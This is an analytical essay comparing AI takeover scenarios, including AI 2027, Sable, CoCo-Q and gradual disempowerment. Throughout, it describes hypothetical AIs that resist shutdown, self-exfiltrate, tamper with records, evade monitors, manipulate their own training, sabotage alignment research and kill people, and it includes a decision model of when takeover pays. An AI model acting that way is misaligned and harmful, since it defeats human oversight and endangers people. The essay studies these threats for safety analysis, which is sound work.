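Max Harms criticised both endings in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which MIRI published in April 2025 as his personal view. He thought the race ending was the only realistic path and the slowdown ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", though he accepted that the slowdown ending wasn't meant to be realistic.

Harms's most important objection is about Agent-4. AI 2027 asks why Agent-4 would try to escape its data centre when OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility. Harms answered that the slowdown ending gives it a reason, because an AI that can foresee a vote to shut it down would prepare for one. He expected it to copy itself elsewhere and set up dead man's switches, which would go off if its controllers tried to shut it down.

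He also doubted that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to leading people, so he thought they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they had, even though they needed a fundamentally different one. He expected that if one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, people who wanted to continue would take the models to other countries. He also found the fair election hard to believe.

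Harms also objected to how OpenBrain trains Safer-2. The company avoids rewarding an AI for nice-looking thoughts, since this could teach it to write innocent thoughts while planning something else. But its researchers try many training methods and keep those that seem to produce a safe AI. Harms argued that selecting hard for AIs that seem safe is a version of the same mistake, because an AI that was very good at hiding its aims would also survive the selection.

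In comments that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, Kokotajlo conceded that the slowdown ending is flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thought the AI would probably find some way to fight back, perhaps by escaping.

Harms also objected to the single dominant company. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors 3–9 months behind, but Harms thought the leading companies would stay much closer together because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal what they don't publish. One AI 2027 author replied that he, too, now thought the race was closer than the scenario suggests, but that it was still reasonable to guess that one company would lead by a couple of months in a few years' time.

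### Close rivals and an AI that resists

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, changes both assumptions. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. The author kept the dates of AI 2027 because he thought changing too many things at once would make the analysis less clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose the events.

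Competition makes the companies sell powerful AIs early. In mid-2027 a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicines. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, even though it knows this could cause overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. People protest in several states. Congress requires companies to submit their best models for security testing, and NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9%. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, uses NeuroMorph's research to train an AI called Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

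In September Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain may catch it. It could copy itself out of the data centre, but it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no alibi if someone noticed. Instead, Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent it allies with Deep-1, a misaligned AI that already handles security and decides which experiments to run.

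The memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious, so the results are ambiguous to human scientists. The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is probably misaligned, and it has Agent-4 shut down. The President soon sells most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but only after Agent-4 has sent itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

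In November Agent-4 publishes itself online, where any government with enough compute can run it, and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and it offers to help them keep up. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that uses Agent-4 and offers 15% of its AI compute to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers and terrorists, and some governments then use it in law enforcement to fight the extra crime. As tension with the United States rises, many governments put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

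On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Elara-3 convinces American leaders that they should make a deal, and they limit their retaliation. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10% and expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

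Elara-3 tells the White House everything but tells other governments only about an arms control treaty. Enforcing the treaty requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute for the first few months. Consensus-1 then takes over. People survive and settle the galaxy under a US-led world government, but they permanently lose three-quarters of space.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Competing AIs |
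|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to Agent-4 | OpenBrain keeps it, and it designs Agent-5 | OpenBrain shuts it down, and it doesn't resist | It escapes and gains control of weapons in several countries |
| Where an aligned AI comes from | Nowhere | OpenBrain trains one after the vote | A rival company already has one |
| Misaligned AIs' share of space | All of it | Less than half | Three-quarters |
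| Who governs people | Almost nobody is left alive | The Oversight Committee, or elected institutions if it gives up power | A US-led world government |

### Which change made the difference

The scenario does not isolate the effect of its two main changes, because the author also changed some smaller assumptions. Alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and persuasion and manipulation by AIs matter more. He thought most of the divergence from AI 2027 came from the two main changes. Checking this would take four stories: one with neither main change, one with only the close rivals, one with only the resistance, and one with both. The slowdown ending can stand in for the story with neither, but a reader has to imagine the two stories with only one change.

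Resistance probably explains why the misaligned AIs get so much. In both the slowdown ending and this scenario, the United States ends up with an aligned AI, China has a misaligned one, and the AIs settle their differences through Consensus-1. But the misaligned side gets three-quarters of space in this scenario, compared with less than half in the slowdown ending. Agent-4's escape gives it weapons and host countries to bargain with. It and Deep-2 can also demand more than their strength justifies, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Agent-4's persuasiveness helps, though many host governments already feared American dominance and might have listened to a less persuasive AI.

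The rivals do more than the government's greater competence to explain why the President shuts Agent-4 down. They supply an AI that can test Agent-4 and take over its work. They also make early sales more likely, and an early sale leads to the hospital deaths that make the public wary. Still, the White House acts on ambiguous evidence, which the committee in the race ending refused to do, so its competence must also matter. One reader commented under the scenario that four deaths would be in the news for a day, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to alarm the public that much. If that is right, the smaller assumption, about government competence, plays a bigger role than the author gave it.

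It is harder to say why Elara-3 is aligned. The author says that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, and that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. This optimism could matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 14%. With a 30% chance each, it would be about 66%. Extra companies therefore help much more when the problem is fairly easy. In the scenario, however, the companies' chances aren't independent, because Elaris relies on NeuroMorph's research.

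The author chose the peaceful ending, in which the deal holds, in large part because it was easier to model. He thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into world war and an attempted takeover. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it enforced a treaty that upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He was surprised that the final version came out so close to the slowdown ending, but he had borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, so the resemblance is weak evidence that AIs would make such a treaty. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

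In the first missing story, with close rivals but no resistance, the President could shut Agent-4 down and hand its work to Elara-3, and the United States would have only Deep-1 to worry about. People would probably do better than in the slowdown ending, since they would already have an aligned AI in October 2027. In the second, with resistance but no close rivals, Agent-4 would escape, and the best American replacement would be Agent-3, which is also misaligned. OpenBrain would have to develop Safer-1 and Safer-2 while Agent-4 was arming other countries, and the AIs' chance of a takeover would surely rise above 10%.

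Months before the competing-AIs scenario appeared, Harms forecast a very similar plot but expected it to end in catastrophe. He thought several leading companies would be close together and Agent-4 would escape. After a shutdown, it would campaign to be recognised as a person, and countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would happily host it. He also agreed that superintelligent AIs could design a joint successor to divide resources among them. In his version, most people come to see AI as a friend or a solution, so the AIs don't need the race ending's bioweapon. They can domesticate people, or have ordinary robots kill them when necessary.

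Harms's world is also more chaotic and has less sensible governments, so this comparison doesn't isolate one assumption either. But the clearest difference is that it has no Elara-3. None of the bargaining AIs is trying to get anything for humans, so humans get nothing. How easy alignment is, which the competing-AIs scenario lists among its minor changes, probably decides whether people have a future.

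## Ask when the AI stops needing human consent: two other takeover stories

An AI that plans to take power has to judge when it no longer needs human consent. Agent-5 in AI 2027 loses little by waiting, but the AIs in other stories have strong rivals or a short working life, so they can't wait as long.

The story of Sable fills the second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became MIRI, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* opens with a much shorter story about CoCo-Q, an AI that wants power but never finds a good opportunity to seize it before its developer deploys a more capable model.

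### Sable leaves the company

Galvanic, the fictional company that develops Sable, sets it a batch of hard mathematical problems and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs. The company doesn't ask Sable for advice or put it in charge of anything. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to acquire knowledge and improve its own thinking. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's alarms, tested only on earlier models, no longer reliably detect thoughts about escape.

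Sable has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it again the next day, strengthening whatever patterns of thought led to correct answers. It repeats certain thoughts while solving a few of the problems so that the training will build them into every later copy. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but a proof would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, and within days Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

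Copies on the customers' networks start to coordinate. They steal the file containing the trained model and get hold of 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail. One copy now runs continuously with nobody watching. From this point Sable needs no one's permission to think, plan or spend money, though it still needs people to generate its electricity and make its chips.

### An epidemic that makes people depend on it

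Sable can't simply make itself more intelligent, because training would alter its goals and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with its own version, which Galvanic releases to the public. Over the next two months, copies befriend isolated people, earn money as remote freelancers under false identities, influence lobbyists and help criminal organisations. Sable also promotes robotics research.

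Three months later, its main worry is that somebody will build a rival AI. It sabotages competing companies but can't reach some military laboratories whose computers have no outside connection, so it turns to force while it still depends on people. Killing everyone would destroy the workforce that keeps its machines running, so it designs a disease that will let it choose whom to save.

Police arrest a researcher for the outbreak, and records show that his AI model had repeatedly warned him against the experiment. Patients need individual treatments, which Sable-mini can design, and people soon devote every GPU in the world to running it. Researchers also work out how to make it twice as fast. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The illness returns a year later, and factories build humanoid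 robots to replace the people who die.

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings and can improve itself without losing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence and builds an industry that doesn't need people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the survivors deliberately, but its power plants and solar collectors would make Earth uninhabitable even if it didn't.

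In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return at the beginning, when Galvanic carries on despite warning signs. They think nobody can stop an AI this capable once it has escaped. A reader less sure of that could place the point of no return more than a year later. Until the robot factories open, people could still cut off Sable's electricity if they knew what it was doing. During the epidemic, however, this would also cut off their only source of treatment.

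### CoCo-Q runs out of time

Redwood Research's story begins in March 2028. CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading AI company, and a small number of researchers direct large fleets of AI agents. The company doesn't fully trust CoCo-Q and restricts what it can do. CoCo-Q mostly does as it is told, but it occasionally sabotages research on alignment and on reading an AI's internal workings, where people struggle to tell deliberate bad work from honest failure. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none offers a promising enough route to power to justify the risk of getting caught.

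In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all of the company's AI research by itself. Redwood Research then writes only that this deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover, so the story includes no officials handing over authority and no moment when force begins. Redwood Research's guess at the threshold is full automation of AI research. It expects a misaligned AI's prospects to improve drastically at that point, because the AI would also be better at planning a takeover and people would oversee it less.

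CoCo-Q relies almost entirely on the job it was given, and its covert acts are small ones within that job. Sable's jobs give it initial access, but until the epidemic it gains most of its resources by theft, fraud and sabotage. Only Sable does damage to make people need it. It causes the epidemic, which persuades hospitals and factories to openly give it roles it could not have stolen, so its path to power ends up combining covert action with human consent. Without the epidemic, it would have to earn those roles slowly, as Agent-5 does.

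### How many people does an AI need?

An earlier essay by Yudkowsky imagined everybody on Earth falling dead at the same moment. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that in a society like the present one this would probably doom the AI too, since people run the power plants. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, jimrandomh, thought this overstated what an AI would need at the outset. It wouldn't have to own a chip factory, for example, if it was confident it could build one later. It could run on stockpiles for a while, and it would have plenty of spare electricity if everything except the data centres shut down.

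In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for this. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. The AIs would already have to be operating robots that can repair the power grid, mine raw materials and build chip factories. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

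Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he based this partly on delivery robots, which had seemed ready to spread widely six years earlier and still hadn't. He argued that robot hands are much worse than human ones and that nobody would want to buy a robot that breaks down every week. He added that chip factories rely on knowledge that workers have never written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on that knowledge, and that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies.

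If Lee is right, Sable kills a tenth of its workforce decades before it can replace them, and its own chip supply might collapse. If Cotra is right, the robot factories could arrive roughly on time. Cotra also thought it hard to rule out that a superintelligence could invent tiny self-replicating machines and never need many robots. Sable eventually invents such machines, but only after the robots have kept its world running.

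An AI could also take control long before it was self-sufficient. Lee accepted that an AI might run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hoped people wouldn't put up with this, and he thought the arrangement would need tens of millions of them. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need a similar number of people.

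An AI that still needs tens of millions of workers would work through institutions mainly because it can't bribe or threaten that many people one at a time, whereas employers and governments already pay and direct them. As robots take over more of the work, the AI needs fewer people. Cotra pointed out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The AI could then do without most institutions, even though it still needed some people.

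### Waiting, and the fear of replacement

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) offers a simple mathematical model of the decision to wait. At each step, people shut the AI down permanently with probability p, unless it has already taken over. The AI multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number less than 1, for each step of delay. Confronting people carries a penalty, C. An aligned AI would treat C as enormous, because seizing power would violate its values.

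For simplicity, suppose the AI earns the same reward r at every step until it is shut down and nothing afterwards, and that a takeover is certain to succeed. Cooperating forever is then worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and taking over at once is worth r / (1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the AI does better by taking over if C is less than about 50r. If the chance of shutdown rises to 10%, that threshold rises to about 91r.

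C is high while the AI depends on people, because wrecking its own power supply would badly damage the AI even if it won. Robots lower C over time, which is a reason to wait, but each month of waiting carries a risk of being shut down or overtaken. If that risk is 1% a month, an AI has a 74% chance of lasting the 30 months between the point of no return and the killing in AI 2027. At 5% a month, the chance falls to 21%. Sable faces a high monthly risk because there are laboratories it can't sabotage, so it attacks before its robots are ready.

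CoCo-Q's position is worse, because its successor is already on the way. Redwood Research argues that an AI like this keeps its influence only if some successor takes power and is willing to serve the earlier AI's goals. CoCo-Q could help bring this about by writing insecure software, collaborating with spies or, most ambitiously, trying to seize control of the company. Like Agent-4, it would struggle to make the successor share its goals.

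Fear of replacement therefore gives an AI a reason to act early, but not a good plan. CoCo-Q holds back even though it has little time left, which makes sense only if it still has something to lose. Perhaps it hopes its successor will want similar things, and being caught would put the company on its guard.

Redwood Research wants people to offer such an AI a deal. A company could offer to fund a foundation that promotes the AI's interests if the AI reveals its misalignment and stops sabotaging safety work. The hardest part would be convincing the AI that people would pay. An AI with a good chance of taking over would probably ignore the offer, so the deal suits one with less than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future.

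This proposal, like the story, assumes that a weaker scheming model appears before a dangerous one. If CoCo-R were the first model to hide its goals, there would be no earlier scheming model to make a deal with. Redwood Research expects that if a model like CoCo-R schemes, an earlier model will have schemed too, but it leaves the argument to others.

### Does Sable need a sudden jump in ability?

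Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025). She objected that the book's case depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this assumption. If progress is continuous, she argued, people will be able to learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of her review by saying that his arguments don't depend on such a leap.

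Max Harms, the critic who expected Agent-4 to resist shutdown, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until long after people have lost power, and said the authors wrote it that way to show that they didn't need an intelligence explosion. He agreed that practice on weaker AIs would help, but said it still wouldn't be practice on an AI that could take over the world. Collier then conceded that she had worded her objection too strongly, but she still thought the story made no sense without a radical break between the first AI of this kind and earlier systems.

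Her narrower objection seems right about the overnight run. Galvanic's alarms worked on every earlier model, but they fail within an hour on this one. If Sable had been only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the engineers might have caught a clumsier attempt first. AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling shows that the story doesn't need all of the book's technical advances. Its Sable thinks in words, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind. But monitors can read words, so this version needs a fuller explanation of why nobody notices.

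Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Galvanic's carelessness is one of the weakest points in the story, and say it is the right place to intervene. They expect real companies to be more careless than Galvanic. Catching the AI might not be enough. The book briefly imagines a government that is warned and decides to be cautious, but foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that better defences against Sable's particular methods would help much, because a superintelligence would find others.

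*Why did you pick this setup?* also sketches a version with no sudden advance. AI spreads gradually through the economy and often does things that nobody quite intended, while people patch the problems as they appear. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to cut people out if they work together. This version requires no escape or epidemic, and people might not notice the change that day.

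## Ask whether the AI needs a plan of its own: accounts of gradual loss of influence

The "ordinary Tuesday" version of Sable's story still needs AIs that decide to work together against people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, drops that assumption. In its account, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI takes over work that used to require them, even if no AI is pursuing that outcome. The paper argues that the loss would be global and permanent, and could even lead to extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well and would no longer control them.

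*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer who can't cook stays hungry after a great harvest. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. A country, for instance, loses control of its food supply if the software that runs it keeps failing in ways nobody can correct, even if that software has no goals.

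### The premises, and what people say against them

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with the reasons institutions treat people tolerably well. They do so partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. If they mistreat everyone they depend on, they face strikes, empty offices and mutinies.

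Critics put more weight on formal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company for AI agents, considers the worry that such companies would accumulate resources at people's expense. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to argue that rights of this kind may not last. As an AI stops depending on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. People can hold out for the share of resources they need only while that share is smaller than what the AI would lose without their cooperation plus what it would lose in a conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 20% of output, and that the AI would lose 30% without their cooperation and another 5% in a conflict. People can then hold out for their share.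 Once robots reduce the first loss to 10%, the total is 15% and they can't. The model assumes an AI that wants what people have, though a company that runs on AI could take its place. The model is also compatible with the critics' view, because laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would protect them, but the two sides disagree about who would enforce those laws.

*Gradual Disempowerment* next claims that AI removes the need for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, accepts that wages will disappear but doubts that people as a whole will become poor. People own the capital, so if AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition from newly built AIs might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax them at more than 50%.

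This helps people who have something to invest, and the critic agrees that wealth would be very concentrated. Everyone else would depend on the state more than before. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but without wages everyone would be like a pensioner, who may go hungry if his pension stops. The security of their property and benefits would depend on a state that no longer needs their labour. Growth might make people cheap to support, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that they still need land, food and energy, and an AI could outbid them for all three.

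Competition then makes it hard to hold back. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does better loses business, and an army that waits for human approval fears losing a war. The critic doubts that this pressure could disempower everyone. A few dozen people run the states and companies that matter, and if their AIs are aligned, those AIs can truthfully warn them and help them reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

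Warnings may not be enough, though. A leader could knowingly accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for life and leaves everything to his AI when he dies, and each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse. A leader can also hold an office without holding power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects. If a government's AI serves the institution rather than the person at its head, presidents could end up in the king's position. The comparison also supports the critic, because English kings lost power through open conflict. Their opponents executed one in 1649 and drove out another in 1688, and a president who noticed his AI ignoring him would presumably try to change it.

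The last premise is that the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another's drift away from human influence. Companies lobby for laws that favor the AI they earn money from, AI-made culture makes it seem natural to hand decisions to AI, and a state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers. The critic answers that the same links could keep things stable, because people with money choose which culture to pay for and will copy those who are visibly flourishing. But culture also shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of what they read and watch influences what they pay for next.

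In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh only make the danger worse. Neither account includes much about loops that would slow it, such as a strike or a political movement of people who have lost their jobs. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. A country where people start losing influence later could learn from one that is already in trouble.

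Two of his examples suggest that resistance works best before AI can do the workers' jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, with little lasting effect. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. The studios still needed writers, so the strike could stop production. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-assisted security forces will eventually be able to hold off a revolution, so their account is most convincing if people wait until then to resist.

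### How misaligned do the AIs have to be?

An AI can have no plan to take power and still not be fully aligned. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most distinctive version of gradual loss of influence needs AIs that don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. Agent-3 in AI 2027 is like this, because it tells OpenBrain's staff what they like to hear. If the AIs were much less aligned, this would be an ordinary takeover story, while people could ask much better aligned AIs how to avoid the danger.

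The critic doubts that AIs would stay at this intermediate level for long. While people gradually lost influence, companies would have millions of AIs, thinking more than 100 times faster than humans, working on alignment for years. If these AIs were honest enough to make some progress, they could make their successors more honest. If they sabotaged the work, they would be plotting after all. The intermediate level could last if the AIs cared only about getting good marks for alignment research, or if people learned how to build truthful AIs and chose not to.

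The second possibility seems more likely, and the critic sketches how it could happen. About 20 companies in several rival blocs build the most advanced AIs, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People buy AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. These customers come to accept AIs spending resources on whatever the AIs prefer. Truthful AI remains on sale, but the people who want it start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. This depends on strong competition between sellers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has no close American rival, so it could sell honest AI without losing many customers if its leaders wanted to and knew how.

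### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for policymakers in July 2025. Between August 2024 and April 2025, CFG listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept the nine most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. CFG then went through the 512 possible combinations of answers, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

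CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research rapidly leads to fully autonomous agents or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete.

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data and AI agents struggle with long tasks. In one ending, A bright winter, investors lose money, doctors learn to cross-check AI recommendations, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool. In the other, Decentralised mayhem, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments. Small firms then have to buy protection from the big AI companies. The people who sell and organise the defence against this AI-caused damage gain the lasting influence.

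Big AI is closer to gradual disempowerment. People come to rely on AI for planning, writing and company, and deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models. A few firms take control of the market, and AI becomes the interface for daily life. The agents still need human oversight, so they have no independent power. In one ending, The agent economy, growth leaves labour and ethics behind. In the other, Silicon blackmail, firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Institutions depend on AI in this scenario, but company owners hold the power, as the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* would expect.

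CFG's method makes some endings less likely to appear. It set aside combinations with neither automated AI research nor a reliable alignment method, because it thought misalignment mattered less when AI was weaker. This removes futures in which mediocre, slightly misaligned AIs gradually reduce people's influence. None of the nine questions covers whether an institution could still work without AI. The longer list of 25 includes public backlash, the kind of brake that Jedlička looks for, but CFG left it off the shorter list because it expected backlash to work mainly through a treaty or slower development. The shortage of scenarios in which people lose influence without any AI planning it is therefore not evidence that such an outcome is unlikely.

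### Counting who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure the loss in their RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a question whatever everyone else wants, and a minimal coalition is a decisive one that would stop being decisive if it lost any member. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

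A committee of ten that needs six votes to decide, much like the one in AI 2027, illustrates these measures. Any six members form a minimal coalition, so there are 210 such coalitions. If some members always vote the way an AI adviser recommends, the AI can be counted as one member who casts all their votes. With four such followers, the AI needs only two of the other six members, while those six can pass a decision without it only if they all agree. That leaves 16 minimal coalitions. With five followers, there are five minimal coalitions, and the AI belongs to all of them. With six, the only minimal coalition is the AI by itself.

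If the AI had this power over every decision, the committee would be in what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as irreversible and want institutions to monitor how close they are to it. An institution can move towards it unevenly. In the committee, the first follower leaves the number of minimal coalitions at 210, but after the fifth, people can no longer win a vote without the AI.

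A single minimal coalition doesn't always mean that AI is in charge, since a human dictator would also be one. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the whole committee has to approve any change to the AI's rules, so the only minimal coalition for that decision consists entirely of people. Anyone using the model therefore has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

AI can change the count by replacing human decision-makers or by gaining decision-making power of its own. It can also control the agenda, which is harder to notice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. For example, all ten members of a committee could vote independently on three budgets without learning that the AI had rejected 27 others.

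Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss could be irreversible. The AIs would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The last two reasons apply even if the AIs don't want to keep power.

Based on the model, he expects thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate that together leave no human really deciding anything. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, and considering a minimum level of human participation in fields such as military operations.

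People can have little influence at one moment without having lost it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate quantities for people's current influence and their chance of avoiding permanent loss. Neither temporary delegation nor dependence alone counts as permanent disempowerment. The existential danger arises when people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement.

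### AI 2027 without the hidden goals

Removing the AI's goals from a takeover story can show how much the story depends on them. For AI 2027, this test keeps the companies, the dates and the AIs' abilities, but makes Agent-4 and every later AI, in both countries, like Agent-3. Each would want to look good to the people who judge its work and have no further aim. The table gives one reading of what would happen to the race ending.

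| Step in the race ending | Does it still happen? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 advises OpenBrain and Agent-4 guards its network | Yes | Nothing, since OpenBrain picks them for their skill |
| The committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 | Probably not | The safety team has no sabotage to discover, so there may be no leaked memo |
| Agent-4 designs Agent-5 | Yes | Agent-5 wants approval and has no loyalty to Agent-4 |
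| Agent-5 gains autonomy and advises officials | Yes | Officials get flattery in place of deliberate manipulation |
| Commanders take people out of the loop | Probably, but perhaps later | They still fear China, but no AI is coordinating the scare on both sides |
| AI directs the special economic zones | Yes | Investors still want profit and governments still want weapons |
| Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs | Not in this form | The AIs have no secret interests to protect, though the governments might still sign a treaty |
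| The AI kills almost everyone | No | It has no reason to |

An AI without a plan of its own would still gain most of the same roles up to the end of 2028. The military role is the least certain, because Agent-5 wins it in AI 2027 by describing terrifying Chinese weapons. An AI that wanted approval might still exaggerate the threat if commanders rewarded it for reports that justified a bigger budget. The factories are more likely if Kokotajlo is right that economic competition alone would get them built.

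Removing the AI's plan also removes the signs of sabotage, which are the clearest warning people get. OpenBrain's researchers might see only a few false alarms and a system that is a little too agreeable. Officials could hand over just as much work with less argument.

By 2029, OpenBrain's leaders and the President would probably hold power, provided they still understood what they were approving. This resembles the slowdown ending, where a small committee holds power, except that nobody would have voted to slow down. When the robot economy ran out of room in 2030, factory owners might outbid residents for land, or officials might move people to make space. Many people could end up much worse off, but they would have more time to object than in a scenario with a bioweapon.

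The point of no return would also come later than December 2027. An Agent-5 without hidden goals would have little reason to resist being switched off, so officials could change their minds until nobody was able to run the factories and the power grid without it, which might take years. OpenBrain's catching Agent-4 and replacing it with an AI that wanted only approval would have prevented the killing but done little to reduce this dependence.

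### Telling a plot from drift

The trends that Boudreaux wants to track would look similar whether or not the AI had a plan of its own. People override an AI less often when it is manipulating them, and also when they are busy and it is usually right. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need signs that an AI was doing something its job and its rewards couldn't explain.

One such sign would be an AI covering its tracks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes an AI that cares only about its reward. Once rewarded, it has no reason to keep hiding its behaviour or to stop people from improving their oversight. If investigators find that an AI has altered old records, or quietly spoiled monitoring research when no score depended on it, a hidden plan becomes much more likely.

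Cooperation between separate AIs would be another sign of a plan. If a hospital and its insurer buy AIs from different companies, drift should leave each AI with the faults that its own maker and customers rewarded. If the two AIs conceal each other's mistakes when neither customer benefits, drift would not easily explain it. Investigators could question the AIs separately, as OpenBrain's researchers do with copies of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

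It also helps to check who gains financially from each new role the AI gets. In an institution that has drifted, somebody usually does, such as a vendor with a larger contract or a manager with a smaller payroll. Computing power that no person ordered is harder to explain by financial gain. A person could still be responsible, however, since an executive who wanted the AI to serve him alone would also have reason to falsify records.

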